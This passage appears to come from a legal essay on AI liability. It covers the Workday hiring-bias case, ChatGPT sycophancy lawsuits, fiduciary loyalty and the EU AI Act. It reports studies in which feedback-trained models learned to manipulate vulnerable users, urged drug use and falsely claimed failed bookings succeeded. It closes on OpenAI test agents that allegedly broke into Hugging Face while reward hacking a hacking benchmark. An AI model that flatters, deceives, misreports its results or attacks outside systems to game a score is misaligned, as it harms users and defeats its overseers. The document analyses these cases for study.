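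In June 2026 Lin went further, holding under California law that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers were liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software counts signs of medical leave or recovery against applicants. But she struck out a new theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

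### Why the claim of intent failed

Mobley also claimed that Workday had intentionally discriminated by race and age. Lin found it plausible that the tools could identify him as Black and over forty from his college and graduation year, but she dismissed the claim because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended the tools to discriminate.

His main argument was that Workday knew what its tools did. Lin answered by citing a Ninth Circuit precedent that requires more than an employer being "merely aware of the adverse consequences" of a policy. If a Workday employee read a report that the software rejects older applicants more often and left it running for the sake of speed, the company would, under *Feeney*'s distinction, have acted "in spite of" the effect.

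The judge did not let the plaintiff rewrite the claim again, but said he could ask to restore it if he found evidence of intent in Workday's files. BIN 1230 correctly reports that she "rejected" the claim, but she did not find that Workday had acted without intent.

A claim that Workday had helped employers discriminate also failed. California law on aiding and abetting requires that the helper knew the employer was breaking the law, and Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated. Accomplice rules are hard to apply when the harmful pattern starts in the software, because a vendor cannot knowingly help an employer do something that the employer does not know it is doing.

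### What delegation does to the evidence

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one lawsuit. By then, four other applicants over forty had each reported hundreds of rejections. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged forty and over who have applied since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI did not recommend after scoring, sorting, ranking or screening their application. The AI must also have either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

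Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform and that hundreds of millions of people might join the case. The first number covers all rejections through Workday, including those by recruiters who had switched the AI off, though several news reports have repeated it as a measure of the case. Lin pointed out that it does not account for the limits in her definition of who could join. She added that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason to keep possible victims from hearing about the case.

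The preliminary order required only plausible allegations of a common policy, and its sole effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that Lin also refused in July 2025 to exclude people screened by HiredScore's tools.

Grouping the claims matters because a disparity too small for any one employer to detect can be obvious across all of the vendor's customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employers each receive applications from 50 older and 50 younger people, and that at each employer the software labels 10 of the older applicants and 13 of the younger ones "strong". A gap of three people is only about 0.7 standard deviations, so each employer could reasonably attribute it to chance. Across all 100 employers, 1,000 of 5,000 older applicants and 1,300 of 5,000 younger ones get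 the label. That gap is about seven standard deviations, and courts commonly treat two or three as significant. Every employer could fulfill a duty to check its own results and still miss the disparity, while the vendor could find it quickly if it had the data.

But the calculation assumes that all 100 employers use the same practice, which Workday denies. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request of 14 September to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, that each customer chooses whether and how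 to use them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject.

If recruiters often ignore the labels, Workday has a good argument about causation. Its argument about agency is weaker, because an employee who prepares a shortlist takes part in hiring even if a manager makes the final choice. Lin had already said in 2025 that the claim covered more than automatic rejection, and that an applicant labeled "low" could count as someone Workday did not recommend.

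Workday also argues that applicants got the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison relies on statements from people who joined the case because employers had turned them down, so it can't show whether the tools made a difference. To find that out, an expert would need to compare success rates for older and younger applicants with the tools on and off, including applicants who got the job.

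According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years so that the parties could find and notify older applicants. Hiring software might also use graduation years as a proxy for age, which could disadvantage those applicants.

### Tests that the plaintiffs cannot see

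Workday says publicly that it tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test results. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by telling customers that the tests existed.

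Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday has no legal right to demand that data from the customers. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce. Workday hires with the same tools, so those reports could help show whether it knew of a disparity.

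Verdicts like the one in *K.G.M.* give companies a reason not to study their users, but Beeler's order offers a way to study people and keep the results secret. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. That is better than no testing, but engineers need the results to repair a model, and the more widely a company uses them for that purpose, the harder it becomes to argue that they were legal advice.

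### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, filed a brief supporting Mobley. It argued that Workday could be liable (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). Lin accepted the agency theory that July.

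A year later President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", required agencies to give such cases low priority, and ordered a review of existing rules and lawsuits. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

Other agencies changed their regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive its funding. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not enforce those rules, which left only the government to do so, and the repeal ended claims under them. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete its rule on how to prove disparate impact in housing and leave the matter to the courts.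 In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending, adopted a rule under which the federal equal credit statute does not cover disparate impact.

None of this ended Mobley's case, since a president cannot repeal a statute. How safe a private claim is depends on where the impact test comes from. Congress wrote the test for race and sex discrimination at work into the statute in 1991. Housing plaintiffs can rely on *Inclusive Communities*. Lending claims are the most exposed, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows impact claims.

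In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, but with an easier defence. The employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot win by pointing to a less harmful alternative, as the last step of the ordinary test allows. This limit applies to the age claims, which are the largest part of Mobley's case.

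Courts also disagree about whether job applicants can bring this kind of claim under the age statute. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees can. Lin has disagreed, most recently in March 2026, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If Workday wins on this point, the age claims of all 15,000 people will fail, regardless of how the software works.

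### Texas, Colorado and the other states

Texas has moved in the same direction as the federal government. Its AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days after notice to fix a violation.

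On the allegations Lin considered in 2024, Workday would not have broken the Texas law. The words "by itself" allow statistics as one piece of evidence, as *Feeney* does. The law also doesn't affect federal claims, so an applicant in Houston can still sue for disparate impact under the federal employment statutes.

Colorado's 2024 AI statute would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. This negligence standard would have applied to both Workday and its customers. Technology companies objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the statute before it took effect. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027 and drops the general duty of care. The new statute focuses on telling people when software helps make an important decision about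 them, explaining unfavourable results, and giving them a chance to correct errors and ask for human review.

With these rights, Mobley might have learned that a program had scored him, and perhaps why, but he still would not have known how it scored everyone else, which he would need to prove a disparity.

Several other states still judge hiring software by its effects. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect. California's regulations of October 2025 treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, even if software does the screening, which is similar to Lin's reasoning. Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A vendor that sells one product nationwide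 therefore has to meet the stricter states' rules, even if Texas law is more lenient.

### Quotas, or nobody to sue

Supporters of the retreat argue that disparate impact law pushes employers towards quotas. They say an employer with unequal numbers faces an expensive lawsuit, and the surest way to avoid one is to hire by race until the numbers look equal. The executive order includes this argument, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is good evidence for it. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion, and threw out the results for fear of being sued. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well then sued the city. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that the city had discriminated by race.

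Supporters also object that the rule holds companies responsible for inequalities they did not create. An accurate skills test will give lower scores, on average, to applicants from a county with worse schools, and a model that accurately predicts the choices of managers who have favoured young recruits for years will favour them too. Workday could make this argument about any disparity that comes from its customers' preferences.

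The quota argument is weaker for software than for an exam that people have already taken. In *Ricci*, the majority accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before giving it. A vendor can likewise retrain a model without graduation dates, or on a better measure of performance, before it scores the next applicant. Nobody loses a promotion they have already earned. But adjusting scores by race or age until each group passes at the same rate again risks creating a quota. The argument about inequalities that others created is stronger, but the first two steps of the disparate impact test already give defendants some protection.

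But an intent rule is hard to apply to patterns that a model learns. The table extends Lin's hypothetical about a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. It lists who could be liable under federal employment law if courts accept her agency theory.

| What people knew | Liable for intentional discrimination | Liable for unjustified disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor designed the tool to reject them, and employers did not know | Vendor | Vendor and employers |
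| The vendor discovered the pattern and kept selling the tool because it was fast | Probably nobody | Vendor and employers |
| Nobody ever checked | Nobody | Vendor and employers |

Treating the vendor as an agent closes the gap in the first row. It does not help intent claims in the other two rows, which are the more likely ways for a harmful pattern to arise in machine learning. Under an intent rule, a company is also safest legally if it never checks for such patterns, because it then has no knowledge from which anyone could infer a purpose.

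In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) try to save rules based on intent. They argue that an AI system's independence shields the people behind it from liability, and propose that courts treat the system's observable pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent when tracing fault back to those people. This might work for a program that searches for ways to exclude a group. It would help less with a tool like Candidate Skills Match, whose observable goal is to match skills. If the tool also excludes older people, that is a side effect, and a court would again have to distinguish between acting "because of" an effect and acting "in spite of" it.

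Disparate impact law is therefore the better fit for hiring software, but it depends on statistics, and the federal retreat from enforcing it makes those statistics harder to get. The EEOC can demand employers' records during an investigation, before anyone has sued. Mobley and the other plaintiffs have to seek applicants' ages and scores from hundreds of companies, some of which have referred them back to Workday. Judge Lin is due to hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs can continue as a group.

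## ChatGPT's training on user approval and the duty of loyalty

Like developers of hiring software, chatbot developers depend on a proxy. They want answers that help people, but it is easier to measure whether people like the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Users, bereaved families and nine US states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on people, mainly under product liability and consumer law. Some scholars would go further and require developers to owe users a duty of loyalty, the same duty that required Boardman to give up his profits.

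### How a mild preference becomes a habit

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with people and praise them whether or not they deserve it. It can arise from a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict the choices. Under the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

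1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time. The formula gives the flattering answer a score about 0.405 higher. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, with a weight such as 0.1. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.405/0.1), or roughly 57. A chatbot that flattered people half the time before training would do so about 98% of the time afterwards. Training would thus turn a slight preference among raters into nearly fixed behaviour, much as a small gap in predicted clicks kept the sawmill's job ad from women.

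In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed a large set of human comparisons and found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's own views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The raters may not have wanted flattery, and the developers who collected their choices were trying to make the chatbot helpful.

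### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A week after the release, OpenAI explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, its engineers changed how the model used memory and newer data, and added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

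A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose a developer scores each answer by its accuracy plus *w* times users' approval. Suppose also that a candid answer gets 9 for accuracy and 6 for approval, while a flattering answer gets 7 and 9. When *w* is 0.5, the candid answer scores higher, by 12 to 11.5. When *w* is 1, the flattering answer scores higher, by 16 to 15, even though the weight on accuracy hasn't changed.

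OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But user approval was a poor test because OpenAI had just trained the model to win it. No test before release measured sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines for its models discourage it. Some of OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of its release process. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users.

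Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the testers explicitly named it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions when its measurements were positive. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

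The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

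OpenAI wanted answers that users liked, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone wanted to reinforce delusions or anger. If the account is accurate, the launch looks negligent. A plaintiff could argue that the company was reckless because it knew of the general risk and heard its testers' doubts, but unease about a model's tone is not clearly a warning of serious danger. After the rollback, OpenAI could no longer say it did not know what training on thumbs-up ratings might do.

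### Experiments with approval, sales and votes

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. One told a simulated user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. In the booking setting, models learned to claim success when a booking had failed.

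The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An invented example with 1,000 users shows why this increases approval. Suppose 980 ordinary users approve of 80% of candid answers and 60% of flattering ones, while 20 vulnerable users approve of 40% of candid answers and 90% of flattering ones.

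| The chatbot's behaviour | Approvals from ordinary users | Approvals from vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 784 | 8 | 792 |
| Flatters everyone | 588 | 18 | 606 |
| Flatters only vulnerable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Flattery targeted at vulnerable users gets the highest approval. A developer who looks only at average approval will see it rise from 79.2% to 80.2% and conclude that the model has improved. A tester who is not vulnerable will also see nothing wrong.

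Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding safety training and by using another model to filter out bad answers during training. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. Language models played the users, so the experiments do not measure how many real people would respond in this way. They do show that a model can learn through training to find such people if they exist. The paper appeared more than five months before the GPT-4o update, so any large developer would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable.

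In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, let simulated audiences choose between competing versions, and trained the models on what won. The models had instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. These are relative increases, so the largest may start from a small base.

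Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the behavior that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

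Both 2025 papers appeared after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. They are evidence of what developers should have known from late 2025, but not of what OpenAI should have known when it launched the update.

### The lawsuits and their theories

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, the first of the main ChatGPT cases. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, users say ChatGPT damaged their own mental health.

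On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy put twelve such cases under joint management and paused them until a judge could take charge of them all. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) did not address whether any claim was sound. OpenAI had supported joint management, and Adam Raine's father had opposed it.

The plaintiffs' legal theories differ in what OpenAI must have known to be liable. The first three rows of the table describe California law, and the last Florida's consumer statute.

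| Theory | What the plaintiffs allege | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and flattery made it unreasonably dangerous | None |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of dependence or delusions | The risk was known or knowable at the time |
| Negligence | OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT carelessly | Carelessness |
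| Deceptive practice | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and reliable when it was not | None for a breach; for civil penalties, OpenAI knew or should have known |

The *design defect* theory fits learned behaviour best. A California plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under either test, it doesn't matter whether an engineer chose the harmful feature or training produced it. The plaintiff must still persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a different chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The defendants argued that software as such could not be a product, but a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the design claim, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The ruling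 came before any trial, and OpenAI's cases are in other courts.

The rollback helps plaintiffs in one respect, because it proves that OpenAI could supply a less sycophantic model within days. But the April update is hard to blame for the harm in these cases, because it was in use for less than a week. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before its release, and Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents are also suing, died in July. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that conversations in February and March encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote this about the update it withdrew. These plaintiffs need to prove that the versions before or after it were also defective. OpenAI calls the earlier version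 "more balanced", but Raine and Lines had been using that line of models.

A *failure to warn* claim depends more on what OpenAI knew or could have known. OpenAI has admitted that it didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has also admitted that its release notes gave too little information. A plaintiff would still have to show that a warning would have made a difference. This may be difficult if the user was already deep in a delusion, although relatives might have acted on the warning.

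The *deceptive practice* theory covers both ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's statements about it. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT to parents as safe for teenagers and to everyone as reliable, while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous answers. It also alleges that ChatGPT misleads people by using the first person and imitating emotion. To prove deception, Florida must show that reasonable consumers were likely to be misled to their detriment, much as in the case against Trivago. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, which under the statute includes any violation where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, even if it did not know.

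Eight more states filed similar suits on 14 October 2026. They mainly claim that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make people dependent.

So far, the rulings in the ChatGPT cases mostly concern procedure. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and both estates sued. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal suit over Soelberg's death. He had "substantial doubt" that the California state cases would resolve every issue in the federal suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account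 locked until a further hearing. His former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT was defective. OpenAI may raise Section 230 and free speech defences, as Meta did.

### What OpenAI allegedly knew and what it allegedly wanted

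Florida makes separate allegations about OpenAI's knowledge and its purpose, and has better evidence of knowledge. To show knowledge, it cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report, in which the company acknowledged that its models might give advice on committing crimes. Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's original launch in 2024 to beat Google and cut months of safety testing to one week, after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, these allegations are good evidence of carelessness and perhaps recklessness. But they concern safety testing in general, and OpenAI could have rushed its tests without knowing that its model flatters people into delusions.

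OpenAI's research provides better evidence on that point. In March 2025, the company and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment on how using ChatGPT affects people. Florida cites its finding that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. Even so, OpenAI knew a month before the update that some of its heaviest users were not doing well.

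Florida alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT sycophantic "to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations" because longer conversations bring in training data and subscriptions. Its most vivid example is Allan Brooks, who became convinced over several weeks that he had broken modern cryptography. ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that the discovery was real and told him he needed a paid subscription to develop it, which he bought at once. A former OpenAI safety researcher, Steven Adler, found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

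These figures are strong evidence of what ChatGPT did but weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted, because training on approval can produce the same conversation without anyone planning it. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That comparison proves little unless we know how many of the users were right.

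To prove intent, plaintiffs would need something like a document showing that staff chose a more sycophantic model to keep people talking. In *Feeney*'s terms, OpenAI would have acted "because of" the dependence. If managers knew that approval ratings encouraged flattery and kept using them to satisfy customers, they acted "in spite of" it. That would be enough for liability under every theory in the table, and it might also support punitive damages in California if the managers consciously disregarded users' safety.

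OpenAI denies trying to hold people's attention. In August 2025, it wrote that it judges success by whether people do what they came to do, not by time spent or clicks. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit that November, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, had been suicidal before he began using it, and had received more than 100 messages directing him to seek help. Those messages matter for causation, but a jury could still fault a design that let the conversations continue after so many of them.

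In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is a reasonable answer to a claim that OpenAI should have predicted one user's crime. It is weaker against a claim that the company should have known how its training affects vulnerable users as a group, the sort of knowledge that counted against Meta in New Mexico.

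### Whether a developer owes users loyalty

A user who enjoys ChatGPT's flattery and suffers no injury can't win a negligence case, but might not need to show harm under fiduciary law. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of AI assistants owe their regular users fiduciary duties, including loyalty. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, users cannot check whether it serves their interests, and they come to rely on it as they share more about themselves.

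A fiduciary must have undertaken to act for the other person, as Lord Justice Millett said in *Mothew*. Power and reliance alone are not enough. An employer, for example, has power over employees without owing them a fiduciary's loyalty. Lange argues that a developer implicitly promises to act in users' interests when it builds an assistant to express concern for them and invite their trust, even if its terms of service deny it. The argument is stronger when the developer built the assistant for companionship or sensitive advice, encourages people to disclose a lot, and expects them to return for months.

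Lange separates three kinds of measurement that a developer might use in training:

- A signal that tracks benefit to users creates no conflict, because optimizing for it is what loyalty requires.
- Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for users' interests. Relying on it is at first a question of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the proxy is failing and leaves it alone because a correction would cost engagement.
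- Engagement tied to keeping customers or making money is a true conflict of interest, because the developer benefits when the number rises whether or not users do.

In the third case, Lange holds that the conflict itself is the breach, even if no user is harmed, much as the family's gain was no defence in *Boardman*.

OpenAI says the thumbs-up signal measured user satisfaction. If so, adding it would be a failure of care, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is evidence against disloyalty. But OpenAI also lists "usage patterns" among the results it considers in A/B tests. The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing employees, that people were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. If managers launched the update partly because of return visits, Lange's third category would also apply.

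OpenAI's gain from engagement is less obvious than Meta's. When a subscriber on a fixed monthly price sends more messages, OpenAI's computing costs rise. The company gains when people renew, move to a more expensive plan or supply useful training data. In early 2026 it also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which gives it a more direct reason to keep people using ChatGPT longer.

Lange says developers should eliminate such a conflict, neutralize it or stop the activity. The first two options resemble those in the SEC's withdrawn rule. To neutralize the conflict, he proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design training, having outsiders review the training, and recording the company's reasons for each decision. He admits that neutralizing may be harder for AI than for financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but training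 a chatbot on engagement builds the developer's interest into its answers. Correcting a sycophantic model does not end the conflict, because the same managers, with the same interest, will decide how to train the next one.

The weak point in Lange's argument is the claim that there is an undertaking, or promise of loyalty, to the user. People use ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets as well as to talk about a divorce, and a friendly tone is weak evidence of such a promise. The argument is much more persuasive for an app that its developer sells as a therapist or companion. Lange proposes his duties as standards for how developers organize their work, not as duties that individual users can already sue to enforce.

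No court in the chatbot cases described here has accepted a duty of loyalty. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, supports one but acknowledges that it does not currently exist. He would base it on the choice to make chatbots seem human and impose it on the companies that design and deploy them, since a tool cannot owe loyalty. For example, if a chatbot's owner took money from payday lenders, the chatbot would have to disclose this when someone asked it about business loans. Erickson sees a risk that a loyal chatbot might overrule its users for their own good. He thinks it should act like a responsible adviser, who may warn people about gambling but doesn't refuse to discuss it.

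### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The idea that technology companies are fiduciaries is older than ChatGPT. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Jack Balkin (2016) argued that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because people have to trust them with sensitive information and cannot monitor what they do with it. He proposed that they owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. This approach appealed to him partly because American law can stop a lawyer from using a client's secrets against the client without violating the lawyer's freedom of speech, and he thought it could regulate online companies on the same basis.

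In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who profit when users spend more time and reveal more data. Facebook's whole business depended on this conflict of interest, whereas a doctor may face one only occasionally. They argued that the new duty would either be too weak to change much or forbid the business model. They also feared that calling the companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting their market power.

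As Balkin pointed out in a later reply, directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' interests. OpenAI's main business is also a *public benefit corporation*, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against other interests. The objection to the business model is harder to answer. A court that took loyalty as seriously as the House of Lords did in *Boardman* would have trouble approving any feed that a company ranks by time spent and funds with advertising.

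Lange responds by limiting the duty to AI assistants that people use over a long period, rather than applying it to online platforms in general, and presents it as an addition to regulation and competition law. This helps because a developer can charge for an assistant without optimizing it for engagement, while a social media company that sells advertising would find it much harder to avoid doing so. But he says that a general-purpose assistant meets his conditions if someone uses it for months, customizes it and trusts it with personal details, which probably describes many millions of ChatGPT's users. For them, he still has to answer Khan and Pozen's objection about a business that profits from the conflict.

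### "With the objective, or the effect"

European lawmakers have dealt with manipulation by AI more directly, without making the developer a fiduciary. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. "Objective" means an aim, not the quantity that engineers maximize. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

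The words "or the effect" suggest that nobody has to intend the distortion, but "purposefully" seems to require intent. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission largely resolves this in favour of effects. It considers that a system can fall under the ban even if neither its provider (the Act's term for the developer) nor its deployer intended it to manipulate anyone. The Commission recognizes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn better human feedback. Williams and colleagues produced the latter in their experiments. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge could give "purposefully" more weight.

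The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, so it applied when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Regulators could not impose fines under the Act until that August. The fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would probably struggle to show that four or five days of excessive flattery changed particular decisions and so caused significant harm. A case like Brooks's would fit the ban's wording better, because he allegedly spent weeks on a false discovery and paid for a subscription to pursue it.

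A provider might argue that it could not have foreseen what its model would learn. The Act's preamble gives some support to this defence, but only where the distortion comes from factors outside the system and beyond the provider's control, and the provider controls the choice of reward signals.

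## California's suit over OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. Unlike the ChatGPT cases, this one concerns internal testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible for most of the attack. This is also the clearest case of alleged reward hacking to reach a court, because the agents seem to have attacked an outside company to find out how OpenAI would score them.

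### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were copies of language models that could run commands and work unsupervised for days. OpenAI gave them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method.

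The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another safety group to OpenAI for six days. They report that the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The developers had not planned this, and an agent given one of these tasks could pass only by cheating.

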